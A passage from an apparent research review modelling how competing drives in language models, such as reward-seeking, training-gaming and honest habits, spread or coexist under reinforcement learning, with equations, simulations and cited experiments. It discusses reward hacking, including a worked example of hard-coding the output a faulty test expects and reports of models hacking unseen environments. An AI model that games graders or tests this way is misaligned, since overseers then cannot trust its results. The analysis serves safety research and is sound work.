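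The middle regime also appears in an earlier model of how populations come to share a language. *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Grammar Acquisition* (Komarova, Niyogi and Nowak, 2001) models a population whose members each use one of n grammars. People whom others understand have more children, so common grammars spread. Children learn their parent's grammar correctly with probability q and otherwise learn one of the others, which acts as mutation. In one plotted case, with ten grammars, the boundaries between regimes fall at q values of about 0.929 and 0.972. Below the lower boundary, only an even mix of grammars is stable. Above the upper boundary, only the dominance of a single grammar is stable. Between them, both outcomes are stable, and which one the population reaches depends on its history.

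For two types, the equation of Komarova and colleagues is identical to Hwang and Hwang's natural-gradient equation if successful communication is the only source of fitness and the two grammars have nothing in common. In that case, c equals twice the error rate. *Coherence thresholds in models of language change and evolution* (2007) finds that a shared language becomes impossible when the error rate exceeds 1/4, which corresponds to c = 0.5. With more types, the two models differ because mutation in Komarova and colleagues' model also depends on how many children each type has. Hwang and Hwang's boundaries are the ones that model approaches when communication makes only a small difference to fitness.

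### Experiments on Qwen models

Hwang and Hwang first tested a small network that was not a language model, then looked for the three regimes in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model. They used 64 multiple-choice questions with ten options each. The model answered with one letter, so they could compute the probability of every answer exactly. Training sampled 16 answers per question and did not compare an answer with itself, which lowers the predicted boundaries to 0.0875 and 0.243.

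When they started from a collapsed model and slowly raised the smoothing strength, the collapse ended at 0.243 in three runs and at 0.240 in the fourth. When they started from a model with nearly equal probabilities and slowly lowered the strength, it collapsed at values between 0.103 and 0.119. At strengths between these two ranges, the model could therefore be either collapsed or nearly balanced, depending on its history, as the theory predicts. Collapse came somewhat above the lower boundary, probably because sampling noise pushed the model out of a weakly stable state. Each run is closer to one observation than to 64, because the questions share the model's parameters and the model collapsed onto the same letter for every question.

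The boundaries depend strongly on the reward. With TTRL's actual majority reward, which gives 1 to the most common answer in the group and 0 to the rest, the boundaries are 0.363 and 0.766 for ten answers and groups of 16. If GRPO divides the reward by its spread but leaves the smoothing term undivided, the strength needed to undo a collapse roughly doubles for the majority reward and rises more than sixfold for the agreement reward.

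The more realistic experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. Hwang and Hwang chose the problems so that the model's most common answer was initially wrong on about half of them. Instead of smoothing, they used a bonus for rare answers, equal to a coefficient times the negative logarithm of an answer's share of its group.

Near collapse, a typical informative group of eight has seven copies of the leading answer and one different answer. The majority reward puts the leader ahead by 1, while the bonus puts the lone answer ahead by ln 7 times the bonus's coefficient, so the lone answer comes out ahead if the coefficient exceeds 1/ln 7, or 0.514. This holds if the algorithm adds the bonus before GRPO's division. If it adds the bonus afterwards, the division has already enlarged the leader's advantage, and the coefficient must be about three times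 as large to reverse a collapse. Preventing a collapse from a broad start takes a coefficient of about 1.375.

The table gives averages after 200 training steps with a coefficient of 0.6. A problem counts as collapsed if one answer makes up at least 95% of its samples. Pass@1 is the probability that a single sample is correct, and pass@32 is the fraction of problems with at least one correct answer in 32 samples.

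| | Before training | No bonus | Bonus before division | Bonus after division |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed problems | 0% | 72.5% | 0.6% | 71.7% |
| Pass@1 | 0.354 | 0.481 | 0.365 | 0.487 |
| Pass@32 | 0.816 | 0.561 | 0.710 | 0.572 |
| Accuracy of the most common answer | 0.537 | 0.504 | 0.518 | 0.500 |

The bonus prevented collapse in all six runs when applied before the division and in none of the five when applied after it. Tests with other coefficients found a threshold between 0.45 and 0.6 before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it, in line with the predictions.

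Compared with training without a bonus, the early bonus raised pass@32 by about 15 percentage points and lowered pass@1 by about 12. Both kinds of training left pass@32 below the original model's, so the bonus only reduced the loss of diversity. Pass@1 was higher without the bonus because the model gave its most common answer more consistently, even though that answer was correct slightly less often than before training.

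Keeping more correct answers among the samples is useful only if something can pick them out. When a separate model trained to judge reasoning steps chose among 32 samples, accuracy was 0.603 before training, 0.526 after training without the bonus, and 0.569 after training with it. With a stronger bonus, at a coefficient of 0.8, pass@1 fell to 0.243 in two runs, and in a third the model almost stopped producing answers in the required format.

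### From answers to drives

These experiments show frequency dependence for answers. Rewarding agreement made common answers more common, and a large enough bonus for rare answers kept several in use. No published experiment appears to show frequency dependence letting two drives coexist in a language model. For drives, the adaptive grader and the bargaining task are still only calculations. In the closest experiment with something like drives, Barzdukas and colleagues taught a small language model to answer as one of two named characters, then rewarded a task that only one of them would do. That character took over almost completely, as the equations for constant rewards predict.

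The results for answers also don't carry over directly, because a drive can give many different answers and two drives can give the same one. Let m₁₁ be the probability that two samples from the first drive match, m₂₂ the same for the second drive, and m₁₂ the probability that a sample from each drive match. Under the agreement reward, the second drive's advantage is

s(p) = p(m₂₂ − m₁₂) + (1 − p)(m₁₂ − m₁₁)

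Its slope is m₁₁ + m₂₂ − 2m₁₂. For each prompt, this is the sum of the squared differences between the two drives' answer probabilities, so it cannot be negative. Rewarding agreement therefore cannot make two drives coexist stably, whatever answers they give. It can let a rare drive take over if that drive always gives the same answer and its rival's answers are widely scattered but sometimes include that one.

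Penalising agreement reverses the slope and can support coexistence, but only to the extent that the drives' answers differ. Suppose each drive always gives its own distinct answer, one drive has a constant reward advantage of 0.2, and the penalty is 0.5 times the probability of a match. The drive with the advantage then settles at a share of 0.7. If an honest drive and a training-gaming drive give identical answers in training, the slope is zero, and neither a penalty for agreement nor a bonus for rare answers helps keep both.

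## What changes when drives improve with practice and win in different contexts?

A drive that improves with practice can overtake a rival that earns more reward at first, so current reward alone no longer determines which one wins. When training covers many kinds of task, the outcome also depends on transfer, meaning how much an update made on one task changes which drive takes control on another. One drive can take over even the tasks where it earns less if transfer is strong, while each task tends to go to the drive that earns the most there if transfer is weak.

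### Skills that grow with use

*Physics of RL* models both effects. Its unit is the environment, meaning one kind of training task together with its grader. In each environment, an episode is reward-seeking with probability p. The average reward of the reward-seeking episodes is X, the reward-seeking skill. The average reward of the others is Y, the local skill, so called because it consists of habits that may help in only one environment. The model's average reward is therefore

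R = pX + (1 − p)Y

Each of the three quantities has its own logit (z for p, x for X and y for Y), which keeps it between 0 and 1. The equations below are a reconstruction by gradient ascent on R, and the post's own version may differ in detail:

dz/dt = p(1 − p)(X − Y)

dx/dt = α p X(1 − X)

dy/dt = β (1 − p) Y(1 − Y)

The first equation is the plain gradient from before, except that the reward advantage X − Y, which the post calls the skill gap, now changes during training. In the other two equations, each skill improves with practice, in proportion to the traffic on its branch, which is p for reward-seeking and 1 − p for local habits. The constants α and β, called learnabilities, measure how quickly each skill improves for a given amount of traffic, relative to how quickly the share responds. Both skills can eventually reach a perfect score, so reward-seeking has no permanent advantage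 built in.

### Two ways for reward-seeking to win

In a single environment, the post finds that reward-seeking can win through a skill gap or through a learnability gap.

If reward-seeking starts with the higher skill, it earns more at first but has to spread before the local skill catches up. Suppose it starts at 1% of episodes with a skill of 0.5, while the local skill is 0.2 and β is 1. Almost all episodes go to the local branch, whose skill reaches 0.5 after about 6.5 units of time. The skill gap accumulated over that time is only 1.125. Under the plain gradient, a drive that starts at 1% needs an accumulated gap of 108 to reach half of all episodes, so reward-seeking barely grows before its advantage is gone. It would reach half only if β were below about 0.01. If its share followed the replicator equation instead, β could be as high as 0.24.

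With a learnability gap, the two branches start equally skilled but reward-seeking improves faster. Its share then rises throughout training if

α p₀ > β(1 − p₀)

and falls throughout if the inequality points the other way. From a starting share of 1%, reward-seeking must be more than 99 times as learnable as the local skill, because it gets so little practice. Using the replicator equation for the share doesn't relax this condition, since the shortage of practice enters through the skill equations.

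It is hard to say which branch would be more learnable in a real model. One commenter on the post suggested that explicit reasoning about reward could help a model discover effective strategies and apply them elsewhere, but thought it quite plausible that drives tied to one context would make the best strategies easier to find.

### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

Suppose there are N environments that start out identical, and that an update in one environment produces a fraction k of the same update in each of the others. If these contributions simply add up, every speed is multiplied by

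1 + (N − 1)k

The fraction k can differ between the share, the reward-seeking skill and the local skill. Adding environments has the same effect as lowering β if the share transfers better than the local skill, and the same effect as raising α if the reward-seeking skill transfers better than the share.

The post focuses on a case where reward-seeking has a skill gap and transfers well, while local skills hardly transfer at all. This hypothesis has some intuitive appeal because, as *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) argues, keeping track of the grader is a reliable way to earn reward under almost any reward function, whereas a trick for one kind of task may be useless on another.

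In this case the post finds a scaling law. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to win, and the boundary between winning and losing is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot. The reconstructed equations explain why. The table gives the number of environments at which reward-seeking reaches half of all episodes before the local skill catches up, using the skills from the example above, β = 1, a k of 0.1 for the share, and no transfer of local skill.

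| Starting share of reward-seeking | Environments needed, plain gradient | Environments needed if the share follows the replicator equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | about 950 | 32 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 9,000 | 53 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 89,000 | 73 |

These numbers are slightly too high, because the calculation ignores the practice that the local branch loses as reward-seeking spreads. Under the plain gradient, a drive that is ten times rarer needs about ten times as many environments, which gives a straight line on logarithmic axes, as in the post. Under the replicator equation, the number of environments needed grows only with the logarithm of the rarity, so the line would bend. The scaling law therefore depends on the update rule as well as the diversity of the tasks.

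The result depends even more on how poorly local skills transfer. It is determined by the ratio of the share's speed to the local skill's speed, and adding environments can multiply this ratio by at most the share's k divided by the local skill's k. If the local skill's k is 0.001 instead of zero, that limit is 100. A drive that starts at 1 in 100 then needs about 25,000 environments instead of 950. A drive that starts at 1 in 1,000 needs the ratio to rise by a factor of 900, so no number of environments is enough.

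The post also simulates environments that differ in their starting shares, skills and learnabilities. They sit at random points in an abstract space, in one of three arrangements, and transfer between them weakens with distance. More diversity still favours reward-seeking, provided that reward-seeking has a skill advantage on average and transfers at least as well as local skills. The slopes of the boundaries are similar in all three arrangements, but the absolute numbers of environments mean little because the distances were rescaled to make the arrangements comparable.

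### What the model leaves out

The post gives its own list of strong and unrealistic assumptions:

- Improving a local skill does nothing for the reward-seeking skill, and the reverse.
- Transfer from different environments adds up linearly.
- Every episode is either reward-seeking or not.
- A single number captures the tendency toward reward-seeking in an environment.

The post also assumes training on all the environments at once, although it reports that a curriculum of increasingly difficult tasks seems to lead to similar conclusions. The first assumption probably understates the strength of reward-seeking. A model that reasons about the grader still has to write working code, so practice at coding should help that branch too. If so, the skill gap might never close, and reward-seeking would then win more easily, as the post acknowledges.

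One of the main objections in the comments is that the model ignores the resources each skill requires. Accounting for them could help or hurt reward-seeking. If reward-seeking lets a network do well everywhere without learning hundreds of separate skills, it may need fewer resources and win whatever its starting share. But if it works only on top of the local skill in each environment, the network needs resources for both, and might do better to put them all into the local skill. The post also sets aside penalties for long reasoning, which would reduce the reward of any branch that uses extra words on the grader. Once both skills are close to perfect, even a small length penalty would put reward-seeking behind.

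The same commenter points out that generality does not distinguish reward-seeking from other abilities, since arithmetic also generalises well and has nothing to do with the grader. This is a serious problem for the scaling law because every episode without reward-seeking counts toward the local branch, even one that succeeds through careful general reasoning. Diverse training would strengthen that reasoning too, so k for the "local" skill might be far from zero.

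Another exchange was about what it would mean for reward-seeking to win. A reward-seeker might behave badly outside training, but it might also behave well because it tries to do what a good grader would reward. A different commenter argued that the post's idea of reward-seeking conflates whether the model plans ahead with whether it treats the grading process as something it can change.

### One drive wins here, another wins there

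To isolate the effect of context, we can hold the skills fixed again. Suppose drive A's reward is 0.3 higher than drive B's in the first context and 0.1 lower in the second, and each context supplies half of the training prompts.

If one share governs both contexts, A's average advantage is 0.1 and A takes over in both. B would take over instead if the first context made up less than a quarter of the prompts. If each context has its own share, A takes over in the first and B in the second, leaving a kludge of narrow motives. The average reward is then 0.05 higher than if A controlled both, so separating the contexts would increase reward if the network could tell them apart.

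Barzdukas and colleagues taught a model to answer as one of two named characters, and each character has close to a single share across both contexts. Alice answers multiple-choice questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. Before reinforcement learning, the model chose each name about half the time under either label. Training only on questions labelled A raised accuracy on them from 0.40 to 0.63 and cut accuracy on questions labelled B from 0.40 to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. Training on questions labelled B had the opposite effect. The first training run included no B-labelled questions, so nothing in it opposed Alice's takeover in that context. The experiment shows complete transfer, but not what happens when training favours a different character in each context.

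Most real cases probably lie between one shared share and two separate ones. Let k be the fraction of a change in one context's log-odds that carries over to the other. If the pressure in each context stays constant, as in the replicator equation, the log-odds of A over B change at the rates

- 0.3 − 0.1k in the first context
- −0.1 + 0.3k in the second

A always gains in the first context. It also gains in the second if k is above one third, because the spillover from its large advantage then outweighs its local disadvantage. More generally, the threshold is the loss in the second context divided by the gain in the first, with each weighted by how often its context appears in training. (Constant pressure combined with transfer is an assumption of this example. A full natural gradient would cancel the spillover between two contexts that the network can distinguish and that training covers.)

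### How the plain gradient can reverse the result

Under the plain gradient, each context's pressure also contains the factor v = p(1 − p), where p is A's share in that context. The rates become

- 0.3v₁ − 0.1k v₂ in the first context
- −0.1v₂ + 0.3k v₁ in the second

As A takes over the first context, v₁ and the spillover both fall toward zero. Both drives are still common in the second context, so B's local advantage continues to act there. The table shows A's share in each context over time, starting from one half in both, with k at 0.5, which is above the threshold.

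| Time | First context, plain gradient | Second context, plain gradient | Second context, constant pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 26 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| 56 | 0.89 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| 200 | 0.96 | 0.16 | over 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 0.02 | over 0.99 |

A first gains in the second context, then loses it almost completely. The same reversal happens for any k between one third and one, given enough time. The first rate minus the second is (1 − k)(0.3v₁ + 0.1v₂), which is always positive, so the gap between A's log-odds in the first context and in the second keeps growing. Eventually v₁ is too small, compared with v₂, for the spillover to keep A growing in the second context. If k is close to one, the reversal may take longer than any real training run.

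A developer who measured the second context at time 26 would see A spreading there and might conclude that it does better than B, although it does worse. In this example, longer training corrects the mistake, but only because the second context is part of training. In a context that training never covers, such as an unusual situation after deployment, nothing opposes the spillover, so even weak transfer accumulates. With k = 0.1, a drive that rises from 50% to 99.99% in training also rises from 50% to 72% in the untrained context.

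### Transfer as gradient overlap

The fraction k comes from the parameters that prompts share. When an update on one prompt changes the network's weights, it can also change the log-odds on another prompt. For small steps, that change is the dot product of the weight update and the gradient of the other prompt's log-odds, so it depends on their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them. A cosine of one means that the two vectors point in the same direction, zero means that they are orthogonal, and a negative value means that strengthening a drive on one prompt weakens it on the other.

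Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, prove a version of this for a model that first chooses a reasoning strategy and then carries it out. The choice is a softmax whose logits are weighted sums of fixed features of the prompt. Writing φ(x) for the list of features, they define the overlap between a new prompt x′ and a training prompt xᵢ as

c(x′, xᵢ) = φ(x′) · φ(xᵢ) / ‖φ(xᵢ)‖²

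If the training prompts' features are orthogonal to one another, the change in the log-odds between two strategies on x′ is the sum of the changes on the training prompts, each multiplied by that prompt's overlap with x′. For example, if there is a single training prompt with an overlap of 0.5, and training multiplies one strategy's odds by 10 on that prompt, it multiplies them by the square root of 10, or about 3.2, on x′.

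Their theorem also describes the end of a long training run with a very weak penalty for leaving the starting model. On the new prompt, only the strategies with the most total support survive, and they keep their original proportions relative to each other. A strategy's support is the sum of the new prompt's overlaps with the training prompts on which that strategy is valid. If none of the surviving strategies works on the new prompt, the model loses an ability it had, even though training never penalised that ability. Unlike in the two-context example, this result does not depend on the size of each strategy's reward advantage, because training continues until the valid strategies have won on every training prompt.

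Cheng and colleagues also trained real models with GRPO. Training Qwen3-14B on mathematics reduced the average number of distinct strategies in 16 answers to a question from 3.24 to 2.66. But 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the original model's 16 answers to the same question. Some of these strategies may have been present in the original model but rare. When the training data also included coding problems, the trained model failed all 1,024 attempts at a contest problem that the original model had solved in 375 of 1,024. One of the original model's correct programs first sorted the numbers, while all of the trained model's programs ran out of time. On another problem, correct answers rose from none to 74.

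These changes fit the idea that training on some prompts shifts the choice of strategy on others. They don't test the formula, because Cheng and colleagues did not measure the overlaps for these problems, and a network's features can change during training. Training on the same mathematics data also moved Qwen and Gemma in opposite directions on many other tasks, so transfer depends on the starting model as well as the tasks.

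### Measured overlaps are small, but transfer is not

If overlap were easy to measure from gradients, developers could estimate k before a long run. In *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model separately on mathematics, science, logic and coding, then compared the total weight change from each run. The average cosine between tasks' weight changes was around 0.00001 with reinforcement learning and around 0.1 or more with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates written answers.

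Part of their explanation is that GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group, so any direction shared by all the answers in a group cancels and only the differences between answers remain. A general style of answering that many tasks share could be among the things that cancel.

Training on one task raised accuracy on the other three by an average of 2.3 percentage points, about a third of the average gain of 6.8 points on the trained task, even though a cosine this small would seem to imply almost no transfer. One possible reason is that the updates share a small useful component but also contain much larger amounts of unrelated noise. If two updates share a component of length 1, and each also contains unrelated noise of length 100, their cosine is only about 0.0001, but the shared component would still have its full effect on both tasks.

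If the accuracy figures mean that ordinary problem-solving has a k of about a third, then under the scaling law in *Physics of RL*, diversity can increase the relative speed of reward-seeking at most threefold, even if reward-seeking transfers perfectly. This comparison is rough, because the figures measure percentage points of accuracy rather than changes in a logit, and the four tasks all involve similar reasoning. But it suggests that a k near zero is a poor default for local skills.

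Training on one subject can also harm performance on another when the overall cosine between their gradients is small. Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score rose to 66.5 after the mathematics stage, then fell to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing. In a separate run that mixed all four subjects, the cosine between the gradients for mathematics and question answering stayed close to zero.

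The average hid opposing effects within the network, where some modules had consistently conflicting gradients and others had consistently aligned ones. Ding and colleagues also looked at the neurons that changed most in separate models trained on each subject. Where training on mathematics and on question answering had changed the same neurons, the changes tended to conflict in layers 3 to 6 and agree in layers 14 to 21. Training on the two subjects mostly changed different neurons, but many of the same neurons were used for answering in both, so a change made for one subject could still disturb the other. Undoing the question-answering changes in a selected 9.8% of the weights recovered 57% of the lost performance in mathematics, with little effect on question answering.

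A positive overall cosine between gradients does not rule out damage to a task. In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), the gradients were aligned in 9 of 16 replicates, but task performance could still suffer substantially in aligned cases. A dot product predicts the effect of one small step, whereas damage can build up over many steps and through the curvature of the loss, which a single gradient does not capture. Ding and colleagues found that mathematics performance was four to seven times as sensitive, measured by curvature, along the direction they selected for repair as along comparable random directions.

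Gradients may still be useful for ranking subjects. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) reports uniformly small cosines between the gradients of different subjects, so it uses only their relative size to choose what to train on next. The overlap is easier to see within a single prompt, where, according to *BPPO* (2026), two correct answers, or two incorrect ones, often push the weights in similar directions.

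None of these studies measured overlap for drives. A more direct approach is to train a behaviour in some environments and look for it in others. Yudelson and Ivanov did this with two large language models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, in *Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*. After training on varied coding environments that allowed reward hacking, both models also hacked in structurally different environments that they had not seen. But hacking can transfer without any reasoning about reward, so a test of the scaling law would have to measure that reasoning separately. *Physics of RL* proposes building small models in which researchers can set the skill gap and the starting share. They would then train the models on one environment at a time and measure how far reward-seeking and each skill carry over to the rest.

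## What if every drive has a say in every action?

When every drive influences every action, a drive can grow without controlling an episode. Its growth depends on whether the actions it favours earn more reward than the alternatives, and drives that favour the same actions grow together. One drive can still crowd out another if their influence runs through several layers of weights, as it usually does in a neural network.

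A language model has no obvious step that picks one drive at random, as the mixture formula does. Its layers add their contributions, and the final softmax turns the totals into token probabilities. A weak drive can therefore shift the probabilities slightly at every token, even when stronger drives favour a different one.

### The voting model

Suppose drive k gives each action y a score uₖ(y), called its vote, and has a strength aₖ. The probability of an action is then

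π(y) ∝ exp(Σₖ aₖ uₖ(y))

Each drive's votes are fixed, and training changes only its strength. A drive's effect on the log-odds between two actions is its strength times the difference between its votes for them.

Raising aₖ slightly changes the logarithm of π(y) at the rate uₖ(y) − ūₖ, where ūₖ is the drive's average vote under the current policy. If action y earns r(y), the effect on the average reward R is

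∂R/∂aₖ = Σ_y π(y) r(y) [uₖ(y) − ūₖ] = Cov(uₖ, r)

so under a plain gradient

daₖ/dt = Cov(uₖ, r)

The covariance is positive when the actions a drive favours tend to earn more than the average. If training uses many prompts, the drive's growth rate is the average of the covariances within each prompt.

A drive's strength enters the right-hand side only through the policy, which is the same for all the drives. A drive with a strength of zero therefore grows as fast as any other with the same votes, whereas in the mixture model a drive with a share of zero can never recover. The zero-strength drive doesn't need to cause the rewarded action, because other drives can do that. The network must already compute its vote, though, even if nothing yet uses it.

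If two drives' votes always match in direction and size, they have the same covariance with reward, so the gap between the drives' strengths never changes and neither displaces the other. If one drive's votes are twice as large as the other's but otherwise the same, its strength grows twice as fast and its effect on the log-odds grows four times as fast.

### Two drives that agree in training

Suppose a coding task includes a faulty test. The model can hard-code the output the test expects, which earns a reward of 1, or write correct code, which earns 0.8 on average. A reward-seeking drive and a narrow habit of copying expected values from test files both vote 1 for hard-coding and 0 for correct code. The rest of the network adds a fixed −3 to the log-odds of hard-coding. If the habit starts with a strength of 1 and reward-seeking with 0, the log-odds are −2 and the model hard-codes 12% of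 the time.

If p is the probability of hard-coding, both strengths grow at the rate 0.2 p(1 − p). After about 56 units of time, p has reached 0.88 and the log-odds have risen by 4. Half of that rise comes from each drive, so the habit is now at 3 and reward-seeking is at 2.

The table shows how this training would change behaviour in three situations, with the same fixed −3 in each.

| Situation | Habit favours | Reward-seeking favours | Unwanted action, before training | Unwanted action, after training |
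|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training task | hard-coding | hard-coding | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| No values to copy, but another trick earns reward | neither action | the trick | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| Grader catches hard-coding | hard-coding | correct code | 0.12 | 0.12 |

In the last situation, the drives pull in opposite directions, so only the gap between their strengths matters. Training left that gap unchanged, and a developer who tested the model there would find no change, even though both drives had grown by 2.

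Varied training favours the more general drive. Suppose there are N equally common kinds of task, each with its own narrow habit, and reward-seeking votes for the rewarded action in all of them. Every prompt strengthens reward-seeking, but only one in N strengthens any given habit, so reward-seeking supplies N/(N + 1) of the rise in log-odds on every task. With ten kinds of task, that is 91%. *Physics of RL* found that a rare reward-seeking drive needs many environments to win, but the voting model has no such threshold, because a drive that starts weak is not at a disadvantage.

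### When an early drive leaves little to gain

Drives in the voting model still interfere with one another indirectly. Once the model nearly always takes the rewarded action, reward hardly varies, and every covariance shrinks toward zero. In the coding example, each drive grows at 0.05 when p is one half but only 0.002 when p is 0.99. If the habit had raised p to 0.99 before the network could compute the reward-seeking vote, reward-seeking would have grown very slowly.

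Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) proved a similar result for circuits, which are sets of weights that together carry out one computation, in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*. They studied a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, as it learned to complete pairs of tokens. One circuit memorises which tokens usually go together. Another, called an induction head, finds where the current token appeared earlier in the text and copies the token that followed it. Both circuits add to the same output.

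Memorisation forms first. The induction head's average gradient then falls to a fraction

f + (1 − f)v

of what it would be without memorisation. Here f is the fraction of tokens too rare to memorise, and v is the fraction of common tokens whose partner in this text is not the usual one. If both are 10%, the induction head gets 19% of its former gradient. The formula is exact only in the limit of a very strong memorisation circuit and a large vocabulary.

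The fraction is the share of the data that memorisation gets wrong or cannot handle. By analogy, if narrow habits already earn most of the reward, a reward-seeking drive would grow mainly on the tasks where those habits fail. This is another reason a steady supply of unfamiliar tasks might strengthen the drive.

### How layers bring competition back

So far each strength has been a single adjustable number. In a layered network, one weight might detect the situation in which a drive applies and another might turn that signal into a vote. The strength is then a product, a = bc. Writing C for the covariance between the vote and the reward, the plain gradient gives

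db/dt = cC and dc/dt = bC

so the strength grows at the rate

da/dt = (b² + c²) C

If the two weights are equal, this is 2aC. The drive now grows in proportion to its own strength, as a rare type does under the replicator equation. A drive with zero strength is no longer always harmless, because it can start growing if only one of its weights is zero. If both are zero, it stays at zero.

With L equal weights in a row, the rate becomes

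da/dt = L a^(2 − 2/L) C

The power of a is 0 for one weight, as in the simple voting model, 1 for two, as in the replicator equation, and 4/3 for three. As more weights are added, it approaches 2, the power in the plain gradient for a rare drive in a mixture.

The number of layers therefore also determines what happens to ties. Suppose the habit starts at 0.02 and reward-seeking at 0.01, the two vote the same way, and training raises the log-odds by 4.

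| Weights multiplied together | Habit's final strength | Reward-seeking's final strength |
|---|---|---|
| One | 2.02 | 2.01 |
| Two | 2.69 | 1.34 |
| Three | 3.79 | 0.24 |

With two weights, the ratio stays at 2 to 1. With three, the leader pulls ahead, and the gap between the reciprocals of the drives' weights stays fixed, as it did for the reciprocal coordinates of tied drives in the mixture model.

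Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can eliminate the weaker drive. In the three-weight case, each weight b grows at the rate Cb² and decays at the rate λb, where λ is the decay strength. A weight above λ/C grows and one below it shrinks, so the stronger drive can hold steady while the weaker one fades. With one weight per drive, decay has the opposite effect and pulls tied drives toward equal strengths.

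### The neural race

Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, derived this kind of growth for networks with many overlapping pathways. In their equations, a weight's rate of change is a sum over all the pathways through it, and each pathway contributes the product of its other weights and the remaining error. A weight that serves many pathways therefore learns faster. If a network could solve its tasks through either shared or separate pathways, the shared ones tend to reduce the error first.

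Saxe and colleagues' main test was a routing problem. A network receives an input in one of M formats and must produce an output in one of M formats, which makes M² possible tasks, and training covers only some of them. With ten formats on each side, shared pathways won reliably once training included about 40% of the combinations, and the network could then also perform combinations it had never seen. The same figure held for image recognition with 1,600 and 10,000 tasks, which they created by rotating the images and shuffling the labels.

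A drive that applies everywhere resembles a shared pathway. In the example with ten kinds of task, suppose each drive's strength is the product of two equal weights and starts at 0.01. Reward-seeking's exponential growth rate is ten times each habit's, so when its strength reaches 4, each habit's is only 0.018. Reward-seeking then supplies more than 99% of the change, compared with 91% in the simple voting model.

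The race depended on small initial weights. When Saxe and colleagues started from large ones, the networks still learned the trained tasks but failed on the untrained combinations. The formula for two weights suggests why. If b and c are large and training barely moves them, b² + c² is nearly constant, so growth no longer depends on the drive's progress. Reinforcement learning on a pretrained model could resemble either case. Drives with well-developed circuits might grow steadily together, while a drive that pretraining left with almost no circuit would start the race far behind.

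### Circuits that compete and cooperate

Experiments on small networks have tested whether circuits inside one network behave like competing types. Sometimes one circuit displaces another, and sometimes they coexist. None of these experiments uses reinforcement learning or involves anything like a motive.

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, trained networks to add numbers modulo p, as on a clock with p hours. Such networks arrange the numbers in circles, each with a different step size between consecutive numbers. A randomly initialized network contains faint traces of every possible circle, but only three to five survive training. Across 50 runs from each of 10 starting sets of number representations, a circle's initial strength correlated at 0.85 with how often it survived. A simple classifier using initial strength and early growth predicted survival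 with 83.8% accuracy.

A head start did not always decide which circles survived, however. When the researchers reduced all but two circles to almost nothing, the stronger of the two always survived, but the network sometimes revived one of the reduced circles instead of keeping the weaker one. The network also needed several circles together to add accurately. With only one left in place it could not do the addition, with two it still made large errors, and with three the error was close to zero.

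Ding and colleagues began with equations from ecology in which species affect each other through the product of their populations. Those equations overfitted the data, and a linear version without the products reproduced the training curves well. This is some evidence against applying the replicator equation directly, since it contains such products. Competition also depended on weight decay. Without it, every circle survived and the network failed to generalise, and fewer circles survived as the decay increased. This fits the calculation above, in which decay eliminates a weaker rival that passes through several layers.

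Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) report a more direct case of one circuit preventing another from forming in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*. They trained a two-layer transformer on sequences from K random processes, each of which moves between ten states with its own fixed probabilities. The network can memorise the K processes and identify which one produced the sequence, or it can learn a general method for estimating the probabilities from the sequence itself. Below about 94 processes, the memorising circuit formed first and the general circuit did not appear. Above 94, the general circuit formed first. At exactly 94 processes, some of the 64 runs with different random seeds developed the general circuit early, and the rest never developed it.

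To explain the split, they used a mixture in which a gate ϑ weights the two circuits' predictions:

prediction ≈ ϑ × (first circuit) + (1 − ϑ) × (second circuit)

Training moves the gate toward whichever circuit currently predicts better. It also multiplies the first circuit's learning signal by ϑ and the second's by 1 − ϑ, so the circuit that falls behind learns more slowly. In *Physics of RL*, practice in proportion to traffic has the same effect. If the gate moves quickly, a small early lead can determine the outcome, even if the trailing circuit would eventually have predicted better.

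Two interventions supported this account. Slowing only the general circuit's learning roughly doubled the threshold of 94 processes, and speeding up memorisation by telling the network which process it was seeing raised the threshold tenfold. However, Gibson and colleagues found that between the threshold and an estimated 7,000 processes, the network first generalised and later switched to memorisation, which achieved a lower training error.

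Circuits can also help competing circuits. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, trained a two-layer transformer to label handwritten characters. Each prompt showed two labelled examples, one from the same class as the character to be labelled. The network first learned to copy the label of the matching example. Later it switched to a partly memorised strategy, in which it recalled the character's usual label and looked for it in the prompt. The two strategies used almost the same second layer but needed the first layer to do different things.

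The copying strategy depended on the memorised strategy that eventually replaced it. On data that only copying could solve, the network made little progress for a long time. When Singh and colleagues gave it the second layer from a network that had finished learning the memorised strategy, it learned copying quickly. They reproduced the whole sequence with a small set of equations. In these, each strategy's strength is a product of three vectors, two of them shared, and using both first-layer vectors at once incurs a penalty. The equations also suggested that copying would last if its disadvantage in accuracy were removed. When the researchers removed it by making the matching example identical to the character in question, copying persisted.

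An honest drive and a reward-seeking one might share components in the same way, in which case training that builds those components would strengthen both.

Shared components also make the winner harder to predict. In a three-layer transformer, Musat and colleagues found three possible induction heads, each using a different pair of layers, and the initial weights determined which one formed. As those weights varied, the outcome changed abruptly between circuits that needed the same layer for different purposes, but gradually between two that shared a component. One circuit won only when a rival's weight also started large, apparently because that rival suppressed the third.

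### The Price equation

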